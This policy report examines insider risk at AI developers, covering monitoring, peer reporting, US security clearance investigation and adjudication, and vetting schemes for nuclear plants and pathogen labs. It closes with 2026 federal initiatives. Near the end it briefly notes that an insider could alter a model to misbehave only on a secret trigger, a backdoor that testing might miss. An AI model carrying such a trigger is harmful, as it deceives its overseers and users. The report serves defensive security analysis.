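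Narrow rules should do better than a general search for odd behaviour. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to send hundreds of confidential files to a personal cloud account, as Ding did, so an alarm for that would rarely be false. But the employer has to monitor for it. NPSA's *Monitoring and Assessment* reports that some organisations in the CPNI study did not regularly use the auditing tools they already owned. In others, one department knew about an employee's troubling behaviour and never told the rest.

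Watching only senior staff and researchers would also be unwise. David Smith, a security guard at the British embassy in Berlin, passed information to Russia. NPSA's *If you have people, you have an Insider Risk* emphasises that he exploited legitimate but low-level access. He was disgruntled and also appears to have taken Russian money, which can keep a person spying after the original grievance has faded. Data-centre technicians and contractors at AI companies similarly have little status and a good deal of physical access.

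Colleagues often notice things that software cannot detect. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of insider attacks on financial firms in which someone else had specific information about the insider's plans in 31% of cases. In about two-thirds of those cases, that person was a coworker. But coworkers may not report what they know because they fear for the insider's career, expect retaliation or believe that management is protecting him.

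*Economic Espionage*, from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes a test of whether employees report suspicious messages. Researchers sent employees three increasingly blatant messages modelled on real approaches by foreign adversaries, then interviewed both those who had reported the messages and those who had not. The reporting rate was no more than 39%. Telling security about a strange message from outside is also much easier than reporting a friend.

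Based on the two studies together, peer reports look useful but limited. A coworker knew of the plans in about a fifth of the financial cases. If those coworkers had reported at the rate MITRE found, their reports would have exposed about 8% of the attacks. This is only a rough guide because the studies measured different things.

Secret Service investigators working with Carnegie Mellon (2005) found that former employees had carried out most of the computer sabotage they studied. According to Shaw and Sellers, dismissed staff committed more than 80% of such incidents. Closing every account as soon as someone leaves costs little, requires no judgement of character, and would have stopped Karl. It does less to prevent theft, because an employee may have finished copying files months earlier, as Ding had. The manner of the departure also matters, as the case of the humiliated chief information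 officer showed. A company that marches people out of the door because it fears them may give them a motive to harm it.

### Trust, privacy and dissent

Monitoring can undermine the goodwill that peer reporting depends on. *An outsider's perspective on insider risk* calls the workforce the best detector of insider risk and says that high trust is associated with lower risk. Causation could run either way, since an organisation with few incidents finds it easier to trust its staff. Still, people who feel their employer treats them as suspects are less likely to help it. Tests that use deception are especially risky. Kelly said that fake phishing emails are routine and that he had never heard of anyone losing a job over one, but that it would be highly unusual to run a sting on an employee chosen at random. American agencies need grounds for suspicion before they run a sting.

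Using the critical path to assess staff intrudes on their privacy, because many of the factors it covers are intimate. An assessor who applied it thoroughly would want to know about Karl's drinking, his debts and his father's illness. NPSA recommends bringing physical, electronic and personnel information together under a single point of accountability. This would get departments to share information, but it would also give a few people a detailed view of everyone's private life. If staff learn that a request for counselling might count against them, some will stop asking for help, and the employer will lose its best chance to take them off the critical path.

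Internal dissent may be the hardest case for an AI company, where employees sometimes believe that their employer is building something dangerous. A researcher gathering evidence of a safety problem for a regulator might read documents outside her project, save copies and contact people outside the company. Her logged activity would look much like a thief's. She would probably be disgruntled as well, and a scoring system that adds points for disgruntlement would rank her as riskier because she complained to her manager.

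An employer can reduce this risk by closely monitoring access to the weights and other critical assets without monitoring employees' opinions. Kelly thought that the insider-threat team, which reads the alerts, should be somewhat separate from the security department to avoid conflicts of interest, much as a company keeps its auditors separate. At an AI company, the team would also need independence from the executives, since whistleblowers are most likely to accuse them.

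## How a United States security clearance is investigated and decided

An engineer cannot apply for a US security clearance herself. Her employer must request it, and may do so only if she needs it for classified work under a contract with a government agency or another cleared company. The National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, the federal rulebook for contractors, forbids companies from building up a reserve of cleared staff for contracts they might win later.

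### The company and its owners

A company needs a facility clearance from the government before it can hold classified information or have staff cleared for it. The agency or contractor that wants the work done must sponsor the company, which signs a security agreement with the government and appoints a facility security officer. The company's most senior managers must obtain clearances at the same level as the facility. Directors who do not need the information can go without a clearance if the board formally excludes them from access.

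Officials also review a company's "foreign ownership, control or influence". The company must declare any foreign person who owns 5% or more of a class of its shares, as well as foreign directors, foreign debts and income from abroad. Foreign ownership does not disqualify a company, but the government must be satisfied that a foreign owner cannot gain access to classified information or interfere with classified contracts. For a passive minority investor, a board resolution that excludes the investor from classified matters may be enough. If the investor can appoint a director, the government usually wants cleared American directors on the board to oversee security. A foreign parent that controls the company may have to hand its voting rights to cleared American citizens. An AI developer that sold a large stake to a foreign sovereign wealth fund could therefore still qualify, though it might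 have to reorganise its board.

### Levels of access, and who can hold them

The government classifies information by the damage its disclosure could do. The Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, has its own two clearances, L and Q, because a separate law governs nuclear secrets. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, sets out which level of investigation each kind of access will require under the government's current reform.

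| Access | What it covers | Investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Information whose disclosure could cause serious damage to national security | Moderate tier |
| Top Secret | Information whose disclosure could cause exceptionally grave damage | High tier |
| Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) | Intelligence sources, methods and analysis, divided into separate compartments | High tier |
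| L | Less sensitive nuclear information, and other information up to Secret | Moderate tier |
| Q | The most sensitive nuclear information, and other information up to Top Secret | High tier |

SCI is a set of closed compartments, not a level above Top Secret. A person with a Top Secret clearance cannot see anything in a compartment until an official approves her for that compartment. L and Q also cover access to special nuclear material, such as plutonium, and the Department of Energy applies the same national standards to anyone who needs that access.

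Only US citizens can hold an ordinary clearance. Naturalised and dual citizens qualify, but permanent residents do not, so neither Linwei Ding nor Abdulrahman Alfozan could have held one.

A non-citizen with rare expertise can sometimes receive a limited access authorisation instead. Executive Order 12968, which governs access to classified information, allows this only for compelling reasons and only for a specific project or contract. Investigators must be able to examine the previous ten years of the person's life, which is difficult if she spent them in a country that will not cooperate. She can see only what the United States would release to her country of citizenship, so a Canadian researcher could qualify for material that an equally trustworthy Iranian colleague could not. For contractors, the authorisation goes no higher than Secret, and it does not cover intelligence or the most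 closely held nuclear information. The arrangement suits a company that needs one particular specialist, but it is not a practical way to clear a few hundred foreign engineers.

### From the questionnaire to the investigator's file

The applicant fills in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86, about her homes, jobs, relatives, foreign travel, debts, drug use and police record. A simpler replacement, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, is barely in use. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, which runs the reform, counted just over 300 completed copies between April and June 2026, in a trial limited to people updating their details. Mistakes on the form often cause delays, and each rejected case takes 12.5 days on average to correct.

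The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then carries out about 95% of investigations across the government. Investigators rely mainly on records for a Secret clearance, and for Top Secret they also interview the applicant and people who know her. *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, an article by a former intelligence official in Homeland Security Newswire, mentions interviews with employers, neighbours, friends and family. Some agencies add a polygraph, despite the test's poor accuracy in screening. *Security Executive Agent*, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's official list of vetting directives, includes one on publicly available social media.

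A Top Secret investigation takes more work than a Secret one, and its price is higher as a result. According to a job-board article, *Why a Cleared Req Sits Open for 90 Days*, DCSA charges civilian agencies $455 for a standard Secret-level investigation and $5,890 for a Top Secret one in the 2026 fiscal year. The agency that orders the investigation pays for it, not the contractor.

DCSA hopes to save labour, and its plan for fiscal years 2026 to 2028 would make virtual interviews the default. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, quotes an official who wants AI "to make these little tiny decisions, and then bring that up to a human". The figures for completed clearances do not yet show anything like a fall from months to hours.

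Federal agencies can let people start work while their investigation continues, after a preliminary determination based on a clean form, fingerprints and a few quick checks. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80% of people start this way, though only about half of agencies supplied data. They still need at least an interim clearance to see classified information.

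Interim access can last longer than intended. In January 2025 President Trump authorised interim access to Top Secret and compartmented information for incoming officials, for up to six months. The broadcaster MS NOW reported, according to Homeland Security Newswire, that one White House aide worked for more than a year without completing the normal clearance process. She has since received a clearance.

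### The 13 guidelines

An adjudicator then reads the file and decides. DCSA makes 85% of the federal government's clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025). Every agency uses the same criteria, set out in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). The Director of National Intelligence serves as the Security Executive Agent, the head of clearance policy.

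| Guideline | Examples of what raises concern |
|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Support for espionage, sabotage, terrorism or the overthrow of the government |
| B. Foreign influence | Relatives, friends, property or business interests abroad that expose a person to pressure |
| C. Foreign preference | Serving another country's interests against those of the US, or hiding a foreign passport |
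| D. Sexual behavior | Criminal or compulsive conduct, or conduct that invites blackmail |
| E. Personal conduct | Lying to investigators, refusing to cooperate, a pattern of breaking rules |
| F. Financial considerations | Unpaid debts or taxes, unexplained wealth |
| G. Alcohol consumption | Drink-driving, drinking at work, binges that impair judgement |
| H. Drug involvement and substance misuse | Illegal drug use, misuse of prescription drugs |
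| I. Psychological conditions | A condition that impairs judgement or reliability |
| J. Criminal conduct | Offences, whether or not anyone brought charges |
| K. Handling protected information | Careless or deliberate mishandling of classified or proprietary information |
| L. Outside activities | Work for a foreign organisation, or another job that creates a conflict of interest |
| M. Use of information technology | Unauthorised access, or copying protected files to an unauthorised system |

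Each guideline lists conditions that could disqualify someone and conditions that could mitigate the concern. The conditions have no points or weights. Adjudicators have to judge the "whole person" by considering all the reliable information in the file, favourable and unfavourable. They consider how serious, recent and frequent the conduct was, the person's age and motives at the time, whether she acted voluntarily, whether she has changed, whether someone could use the matter to coerce her, and how likely she is to do it again. They can refuse a clearance because of one serious problem or several small ones that form a pattern.

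Adjudicators may not draw a negative inference merely because an applicant has had mental health counselling. This rule should reassure staff who fear that asking for help will end their careers, if they know about it and believe it. An agency also may not refuse someone a clearance solely because of an examiner's reading of a polygraph chart.

The applicant otherwise has to make the case for clearance. Adjudicators can grant eligibility only if it is "clearly consistent" with the national interest, and they must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. Hostile insiders are rare, so this rule must turn away many people who would never have done harm. The government can tolerate that because nobody has a right to a clearance. The same rule would make hiring harder for a company competing for a few hundred people who can train frontier models.

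### An AI engineer applies

Sofia is a hypothetical engineer at an AI company that has won a classified contract. She became a US citizen eight years ago and still holds the passport of the country where she was born. Her parents and brother live there, and her brother works for a state-owned telephone company. Her shares in her employer are worth about $6 million on paper. She also owns a small stake in a friend's start-up in her birth country and advises it without pay. As a student she smoked cannabis most weeks, and she took MDMA at parties until 18 months ago.

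Sofia's relatives bring her case under guideline B, which treats contact with foreign family as a concern when it creates a heightened risk of pressure or manipulation. Adjudicators must consider which country the relatives live in and whether it is known to target Americans for secrets. The same family would concern them much less in Canada than in China. SEAD 4 accepts casual and infrequent contact as mitigation, but Sofia's weekly calls home would hardly count. She would have a stronger case if she could show deep ties in the United States, such as a husband, children and a house, because an adjudicator could then conclude that she would put American interests first. Her brother's government job would remain a concern, however, because his employer could use it to put pressure on her.

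The second passport falls under guideline C. Dual citizenship is not disqualifying by itself, but concealing the passport or using it to enter or leave the United States could be.

Under Guideline F, wealth is a concern if it is unexplained, and Sofia can explain her $6 million with grant letters and tax returns. Those returns need to be in order, because failing to file or pay is also a listed concern and share awards complicate taxes. A large loan against the shares could also hurt her, because she might be unable to meet her debts if their value fell.

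Her stake in the start-up is a foreign business interest under guideline B, but she can argue that it is too small to influence her. Guideline L covers her unpaid advice to the company. A security office might decide that the role creates no conflict, and if not, she could resign. Guideline L also applies to quite ordinary activity in AI, because it covers work for any organisation, foreign or American, that discusses or publishes material on "protected technology". That might include an engineer's work reviewing papers for a policy institute.

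Sofia's drug use falls under guideline H and, because possession was illegal, probably guideline J as well. Cannabis counts even where state law allows it, because SEAD 4 uses the federal definition of a controlled substance. Sofia can point to 18 months without drugs, say that she no longer sees the friends she took them with, and sign a statement that any further use would be grounds for revoking her eligibility. No fixed period of abstinence guarantees that she will be cleared. If she were still using drugs, a law known as the Bond Amendment would forbid the agency to clear her, and the agency could not waive it.

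Leaving the MDMA off the form would probably hurt Sofia's case more than having taken it. Deliberate omission falls under guideline E, and refusing to answer truthfully normally leads to an unfavourable decision. If she had panicked and left it out, her best course would be to correct the form before an investigator confronted her.

An adjudicator could reasonably decide her case either way. He could approve or deny her clearance, approve it with a warning, or approve it on conditions such as extra monitoring, restricted access or regular financial statements. The decision would probably depend on the country and on her brother. A plan to join an American competitor would not fall under any of the 13 guidelines, but Guideline K covers proprietary information, so it would count if an earlier employer had dismissed her for copying its files.

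### Access, continuous vetting and appeal

If Sofia receives a clearance, she signs a nondisclosure agreement that binds her for life, and her employer briefs her on the rules. She must report certain events to the security office, including foreign travel and some contacts with foreigners.

Until recently the government would have investigated her again after several years. It now uses continuous vetting, which automatically checks records for as long as a person has access. The checks cover government and public data, including an FBI service that reports new arrests. At the end of June 2026 DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. The trade site ExecutiveGov reported that contractor staff must still submit a new questionnaire every five years.

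Continuous vetting is a sensible response to the finding that most known insiders became disloyal after they were hired. The security office can learn of an arrest or a debt default in days instead of years. But official and commercial records would not reveal uploads like Ding's.

The checks also create work for officials. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, reports that the volume of alerts they must review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in the 2023 fiscal year to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025. The number of alerts awaiting a full investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the spring of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's supplement. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reported that contractors at a meeting with DCSA complained of not knowing how long an alert will take to resolve, and said that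 an open alert can stop an employee from moving to a new contract.

If the agency refuses a clearance, the applicant is entitled to a written explanation and may reply, with a lawyer's help at her own expense, and appeal to a panel. Contractors' employees in the defence system can have a hearing before an administrative judge. SEAD 4 creates no right enforceable in court, and since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling judges have generally declined to review the merits of a refusal. Sofia could win in court over a procedural mistake, but could not ask the court to decide that she is trustworthy.

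### How long it takes

Contractors wait longer than the government-wide average. The government-wide figures below come from the Performance Accountability Council, and the figures for defence contractors come from ClearanceJobs.

| Initial clearances | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Whole government, January to March 2026, fastest 90% of cases | 148 days | 85 days |
| Government's target | 75 days | 40 days |
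| Defence contractors, mid-2026, all cases | 243 days | 197 days |
| Contractors' time spent on investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Contractors' time spent on adjudication | 126 days | 117 days |

The government-wide row covers everyone in the high and moderate tiers who needs national security vetting, including some people in sensitive posts without a clearance. The contractor figures include the slowest tenth of cases, so part of the gap between the rows comes from how cases are counted. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret at the end of 2025, but those figures left out the slowest tenth, so the apparent rise since then may not be real. For contractors, the largest share of the wait now comes after the investigation, while the file waits for an adjudicator or is under review.

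DCSA's backlog of investigations is much smaller than in 2024, when it was about 259,000. It fell to a low of 98,000 in January 2026 and has since grown, but it is unclear by how much because the council's two publications for the same quarter give different figures, 121,000 and more than 152,000.

Official figures on clearance processing times from before 2025 are unreliable. GAO checked 305 statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found 63% of them inaccurate or incomplete. To calculate the average for the fastest 90% of cases, DCSA should have removed only the slowest tenth overall, but it also removed the slowest tenth at each stage, which made every stage look quicker than it was. For one agency, DCSA calculated 28 days for the first stage when the correct figure was 36. DCSA made this mistake from 2020 to 2024, and the results went into the reports that Congress and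 the public used to judge the reform.

The number of cleared people is uncertain. Five of the seven agencies gave two different totals for their own cleared staff on the same form. The common estimate of about four million is plausible, because DCSA says its continuous vetting covers roughly 984,000 contractor staff, about a quarter of those enrolled. That implies a total enrollment of about 3.9 million, which includes some people without clearances and leaves out some who work for intelligence agencies.

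### The unfinished reform

The government began reforming personnel vetting in 2018 under a program called Trusted Workforce 2.0. The program is replacing five investigation tiers with three, and periodic reinvestigation with continuous vetting. It was due to finish in 2026 and is now due in 2028. In April 2026, the FBI became the first agency approved to investigate under the new standards, and the rest have until the end of September 2027.

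Much of the delay comes from the computer system behind the reform, the National Background Investigation Services. The Defense Department began work on it in 2016, a year after hackers stole vetting files and other records on more than 22 million people from the government's personnel office. A vetting file contains what a foreign intelligence service would want to know to recruit or blackmail someone, so a government or company that collects such files has to guard them as carefully as the secrets that vetting protects.

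The department expected to finish the system in 2019. By 2024 the department had spent $2.4 billion, more than half of it on keeping the old systems running, and it expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. Czyz judged the new cost estimate reliable, but not the schedule, which has development ending in September 2027. The managers have not worked out which tasks would delay the whole project if they slipped, and they defend this as part of a more flexible way of developing software. It is hard to share their confidence because they have missed every earlier deadline.

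### Moving between agencies

When a cleared person moves from one agency to another, Security Executive Agent Directive 7 (SEAD 7) normally requires the new agency to accept the old one's investigation and decision at the same or a lower level. The new agency has five business days to decide. It can reexamine the case if damaging information has emerged, if the last investigation is more than seven years old, or if the original clearance was temporary or had conditions. It can also require a polygraph that the first agency did not. Transfers within the Defense Department take about two days. GAO found in 2024 that government-wide data were too poor to determine how often agencies accept one another's decisions.

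Reciprocity between two American agencies works because both apply SEAD 4, record their decisions in shared databases and answer to the same Security Executive Agent. Two countries have no such shared rules, databases or authority, and SEAD 7 does not oblige any American agency to accept a British or Australian clearance. Such a clearance counts only to the extent that an agreement between the governments provides.

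### Why a laboratory cannot clear its whole staff

An AI company might reasonably ask the government to clear everyone who can reach its model weights. At the price civilian agencies pay, Top Secret investigations for 3,000 people would cost about $17.7 million, which would not be a serious obstacle. DCSA conducts about two million background investigations of all kinds a year, so the extra cases would not overwhelm it.

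Most of the 3,000 cannot get a clearance under the rules, because they have no classified information to see and so no agency has grounds to sponsor them. The government cannot easily create those grounds by classifying the weights, because with narrow exceptions it can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. SEAD 4 also covers people in "sensitive positions" who see nothing classified, but only if the position is within a government agency or supports one. That excludes an engineer who trains a company's own commercial model.

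Non-citizens would be left out even if the sponsor wanted to include them. If the company then restricted the weights to cleared staff, it would immediately lose some of its researchers, and new American recruits might wait eight months before they could do their jobs.

The company learns whether an employee is eligible for a clearance, but it does not normally see the investigators' file. An engineer with a clean record and a grudge against her manager would look the same to the company as any other cleared employee.

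## Government vetting of private employees who handle nothing classified

The US government already requires vetting for many private employees who handle nothing classified but could do great harm in their jobs, such as those at nuclear power plants and in laboratories that hold dangerous germs. The requirement is based on the danger of what employees can access, so it applies to privately owned materials and facilities too. Vetting on this basis avoids the main obstacle to clearing an AI developer's staff, which is that most of them have no government secrets to see.

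### Nuclear power plants

Private companies own most American nuclear power plants, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses the plants, sets the vetting rules in 10 CFR 73.56. Anyone who wants to enter a plant's protected area without an escort has to pass the vetting. So does anyone who could affect the plant's safety or security electronically, even from outside the site. The equivalent of this second group at an AI company would be administrators who can log in to the training clusters from home.

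The applicant first gives written consent and discloses her history. The company confirms her identity and, if she is a foreign national, her immigration status. It checks her last three years of employment and her full credit history, and asks people about her character, including some she did not name as referees. The company takes her fingerprints, and the commission sends them to the FBI for a criminal records check. She takes a standard personality test, which a psychologist or psychiatrist interprets. A clinical interview follows if the results are worrying or she will hold a critical job, such as operating the reactor.

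The checks continue once she has access. Employees learn to recognise troubling behaviour in colleagues and must report it, along with any arrests of their own. Supervisors review their staff every year. The company repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years. For people in critical jobs, it repeats those checks at least every three years and the psychological assessment every five. A separate rule requires random drug and alcohol tests. Under such a system, the colleagues of Karl, the invented administrator who sabotaged a model, would have had to report his missed shifts and borrowed login. It is less certain that they would have done so, because few employees in MITRE's experiment reported even blatant approaches from strangers.

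The government sets the standard and inspects the programme, but a "reviewing official" at the company weighs the findings and decides whether to grant access. An applicant who is refused can see the grounds and ask for an impartial review by managers who took no part in the decision. In a 2012 dispute between the operator Exelon and a union, a federal appeals court held that the rules also allowed review by an outside arbitrator.

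Sabotage was rare before the commission adopted the rule in 1991, so nobody can say how much these checks have prevented. In 1979 two trainee operators at the Surry plant in Virginia poured caustic soda over new fuel, and said they had wanted to expose poor security. Their case suggests a limit to the checks, because credit and criminal checks are poorly suited to finding people with a motive like that. An AI company is likely to employ more such people than a power plant does.

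### Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died. Congress responded in 2002 by requiring an FBI security risk assessment of anyone who works with "select agents", the listed pathogens and toxins that include the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. Applicants submit a form and fingerprints, and the FBI searches criminal, immigration, terrorism and other databases. The Department of Health and Human Services then grants or refuses access. The Department of Agriculture does so for some of the agents that threaten crops and livestock.

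The grounds for exclusion are mostly facts that a database can hold. The law bars:

- anyone convicted of, or under indictment for, a crime that carries more than a year in prison, and fugitives
- unlawful users of controlled drugs
- anyone whom an authority has formally found mentally incompetent or committed to a mental institution
- anyone with a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces
- people who are in the country unlawfully
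- nationals of countries that the US lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents, and agents of those governments
- members of terrorist organisations

The departments may also refuse anyone a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. Approval lasts no more than three years.

A scientist can predict the result from this list, but not from the 13 guidelines for a security clearance. The assessment is cheap to run and leaves little room for an official's prejudices, but it omits most of what a nuclear plant would look at. Nobody interviews the applicant, phones a referee, examines her debts or assesses her psychologically. Linwei Ding would very probably have passed while he was copying Google's files. He had no known criminal record, he was a permanent resident by then, and China is not on the list of terrorism sponsors.

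### What the assessment would have made of Bruce Ivins

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters. He was a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court tested the case. In 2011 the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence linking the letters to a flask in his laboratory was weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. Some of his colleagues never accepted the FBI's conclusion.

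The security risk assessment did not exist in 2001, but Ivins would almost certainly have passed it. He was a US citizen with no conviction, and no court had committed him to an institution. He was still working with anthrax years after the assessments began.

A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later read his medical records with a judge's permission and found that he already had a serious psychiatric history when the Army hired him. The panel thought this history should have disqualified him. He had broken into a sorority's houses because he was obsessed with the organisation, and in 2000 he told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman. An assessment that covers only convictions and formal commitments could not have picked up any of this.

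But a deeper investigation might not have stopped him either. Ivins had signed forms allowing the Army to obtain his treatment records, and the panel found that nobody had followed up on them. The panel also had the benefit of hindsight. Many people with psychiatric histories never harm anyone, and a laboratory that barred all of them would lose good scientists. Ivins differed from them in his burglaries and his talk of poison, and people who knew him were the most likely source of that information.

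Since 2012, the US government has required laboratories that hold the most dangerous biological agents, including anthrax, to assess each person's suitability before giving them access and to monitor it afterwards. The FBI still checks people against its databases, but the employer judges their character.

### The Human Reliability Program

The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program is the strictest of these schemes. It covers people who work on nuclear explosives or have access to large quantities of weapons-usable nuclear material. Most of them work for the private contractors that run the department's laboratories and plants. Unlike power-plant workers, they also need a Q clearance. The programme is relevant here because the department uses it to protect the material, after already deciding that these people can be trusted with secrets.

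Certification lasts a year. Renewal requires a supervisor's review, a medical assessment that includes an interview with a psychologist, and a security review by the department. Employees take random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year, and some posts also require a counterintelligence evaluation that can include a polygraph. Use of a hallucinogen in the previous five years disqualifies an employee. Sofia, the hypothetical engineer who gave up MDMA 18 months ago, might get her clearance but still fail certification if officials counted MDMA as a hallucinogen.

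A supervisor who has reason to doubt someone's reliability must take her off sensitive duties at once. Under the rules, removal is a precaution and not in itself grounds for cutting her pay. Karl's manager could have used such a rule without accusing him of anything.

| | Nuclear power plant | Pathogen laboratory | Human Reliability Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | The company, with an FBI criminal-record search | The FBI; also the laboratory, for the most dangerous agents | The Energy Department, supervisors, doctors and psychologists |
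| Who decides | The company | A federal department; also the laboratory, for the most dangerous agents | The Energy Department |
| Non-citizens | Eligible | Eligible, with exceptions for terrorism sponsors | Ineligible, because they cannot hold a Q clearance |
| Renewal | Record checks every three or five years | At least every three years | Every year |
| Appeal by the person refused | To other managers, and sometimes an arbitrator | In writing to the department, then to a court | A certified employee can have a hearing before an administrative judge |

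A nuclear power-plant worker can appeal a refusal only within her own company, unless her union contract provides for an arbitrator. The pathogen scheme is much better because a worker can challenge a federal department's refusal in court. Its grounds for refusal are also specific enough for a judge to review, whereas the nuclear standard, "trustworthy and reliable", is mostly a matter of opinion.

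### What the government has offered AI companies

Frank Cilluffo, a former White House homeland security official, told a congressional hearing in July 2026 that a Chinese intelligence officer today would be "looking at frontier model companies" (Defense One, 2026). He wanted the United States to rethink counterintelligence because the government no longer holds many of the secrets worth stealing.

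President Trump had made a modest start the month before. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June, gave the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" shared threat intelligence, joint exercises, better security at data centres and "assisting with personnel vetting", so an agency could meet its deadline without vetting anyone. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) also describes the effort as voluntary.

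The memorandum does not explain what vetting assistance would consist of. It might be as simple as officials advising a company on how to design its own checks, or describing how foreign services approach engineers. Officials might also search government records for the names of people about to receive access to model weights. Such searches would be far more useful, because an intelligence agency may know of a recruit's undeclared dealings with a foreign ministry, which no commercial background check would find. They would also be much more delicate legally, because the memorandum must be carried out within existing law and budgets and so gives agencies no new power to disclose what is in their files.

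The 120-day deadline passed on 3 October, and public reporting up to late November mentions no partnership that includes vetting. Four days after the deadline, Senator Jim Banks wrote to the defence secretary and the White House budget director to ask for closer cooperation with AI companies on insider threats. According to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*, he wanted the Pentagon to find out what counterintelligence measures the companies had and how they controlled employees' access. He also asked which Pentagon offices were responsible. The Pentagon would probably know these things already if a partnership were working. But the agencies may be working with companies without announcing it, and the memorandum provides for a classified annex.

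In April, Banks and Senator Chuck Grassley had written to nine of the companies with similar questions about how they guard against Chinese espionage, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). His October letter relied on Ding's espionage conviction, which no longer stood. The trade-secret convictions still support his point that company security can fail, but they are weaker evidence of a state operation.

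### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's approach to AI (CNN, *Trump announces leadership of AI task force*, 2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) The force's chair, Jay Clayton, is the Director of National Intelligence and so heads clearance policy. Another of its leaders, Scott Kupor, runs the Office of Personnel Management, which sets the standards for who is suitable for federal jobs. Both are therefore very well placed to propose a vetting scheme for AI staff.

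Neither appears to have proposed one in public. The task force has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to make recommendations, and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton's priority is getting companies to report incidents. According to MeriTalk, Kupor said in October that products should be "appropriately vetted", by which he meant testing models before release. He also wants outside auditors and some way for the government to verify companies' claims. An audit could cover how a company screens its staff, though he did not mention that.

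After the force's first meeting, Clayton called commercial and state espionage "realities". He cited the OpenAI recording case but did not claim that a state was behind it. The meeting set up committees on incident reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. Staff vetting could fall under any of them, but it is not among their stated tasks.

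On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force of its own to stop foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters from compromising American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Prosecutors usually act after the harm is done, as they did with Ding. They may deter some theft, but they do not help a company decide whom to trust with its weights.

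### Bills in Congress

The most specific proposal is S. 5601, which Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 29 September 2026. It would cover only companies that hold or seek at least $100 million in Pentagon contracts involving AI, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). A company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or use a model from a company that did.

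When bidding, such a supplier would have to report its policies on personnel vetting, insider threats, access controls and the protection of model weights, and it would then have to recertify that information at least every 90 days. It would also have 72 hours to notify the Pentagon of anything that poses an acute national security risk, and the Pentagon would then have a week to tell Congress. As reported, the bill sets no minimum standard of vetting, so a company with weak checks could comply by describing them accurately, although the Pentagon could then buy from another supplier.

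The bill's link to defence contracts also leaves gaps. The Pentagon left Anthropic out of the agreements it announced with eight companies in May, and is still in dispute with the company. If the dispute continues, the bill might not cover Anthropic, a leading developer whose weights would be just as attractive to thieves without a defence contract.

Other proposals would produce advice or reports. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee calls for guidance that identifies the roles, models and training infrastructure that need stronger protection, and recommends vetting people according to how sensitive their access is. Grading staff by access is sensible, but under the amendment no AI contractor would have to adopt any of the guidance. Banks has also worked on language for the annual defence bill that would make AI companies with government contracts report potential insider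 threats. In Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, he linked the proposal to Chinese nationals working at the companies. S. 4656, a Senate bill published on GovInfo, lists "compromised personnel" among the ways a foreign adversary might get at an AI model.

The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would have the NSA's AI Security Center write a playbook for protecting AI systems that could match or surpass human experts in areas such as cyber operations or work on biological weapons. FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill* reports that the playbook would cover model weights, insider threats and weak points in the supply chain, and that the NSA would interview experts and visit facilities before writing it. ExecutiveGov's *Senators Introduce AI Security Readiness Act* reports that Congress would get a first report 180 days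 after the bill became law and another a year later, each with a public version.

A similar playbook provision in an Intelligence Authorization Act, the yearly legislation for the intelligence agencies, goes further into personnel matters. According to ClearanceJobs, the topics it lists include clearance adjudications as well as insider threats. A public playbook could help a company that has never dealt with a foreign intelligence service, but it could not give the company access to FBI records or give its employees a right of appeal.

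Congress may well regulate AI models before it regulates the people who build them. The American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would require developers to let the NSA test powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes reviews of a model's capabilities, training and safety tests, but does not mention staff. Such a review might miss a model that an insider had altered to misbehave only in response to a secret trigger.

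### Voluntary help

The government can therefore help willing companies vet their staff, pass a law that requires vetting, or bring AI staff into the clearance system. Only voluntary help could begin next month. It also suits a government that does not yet know what works, because a partnership is easier to change than a statute.

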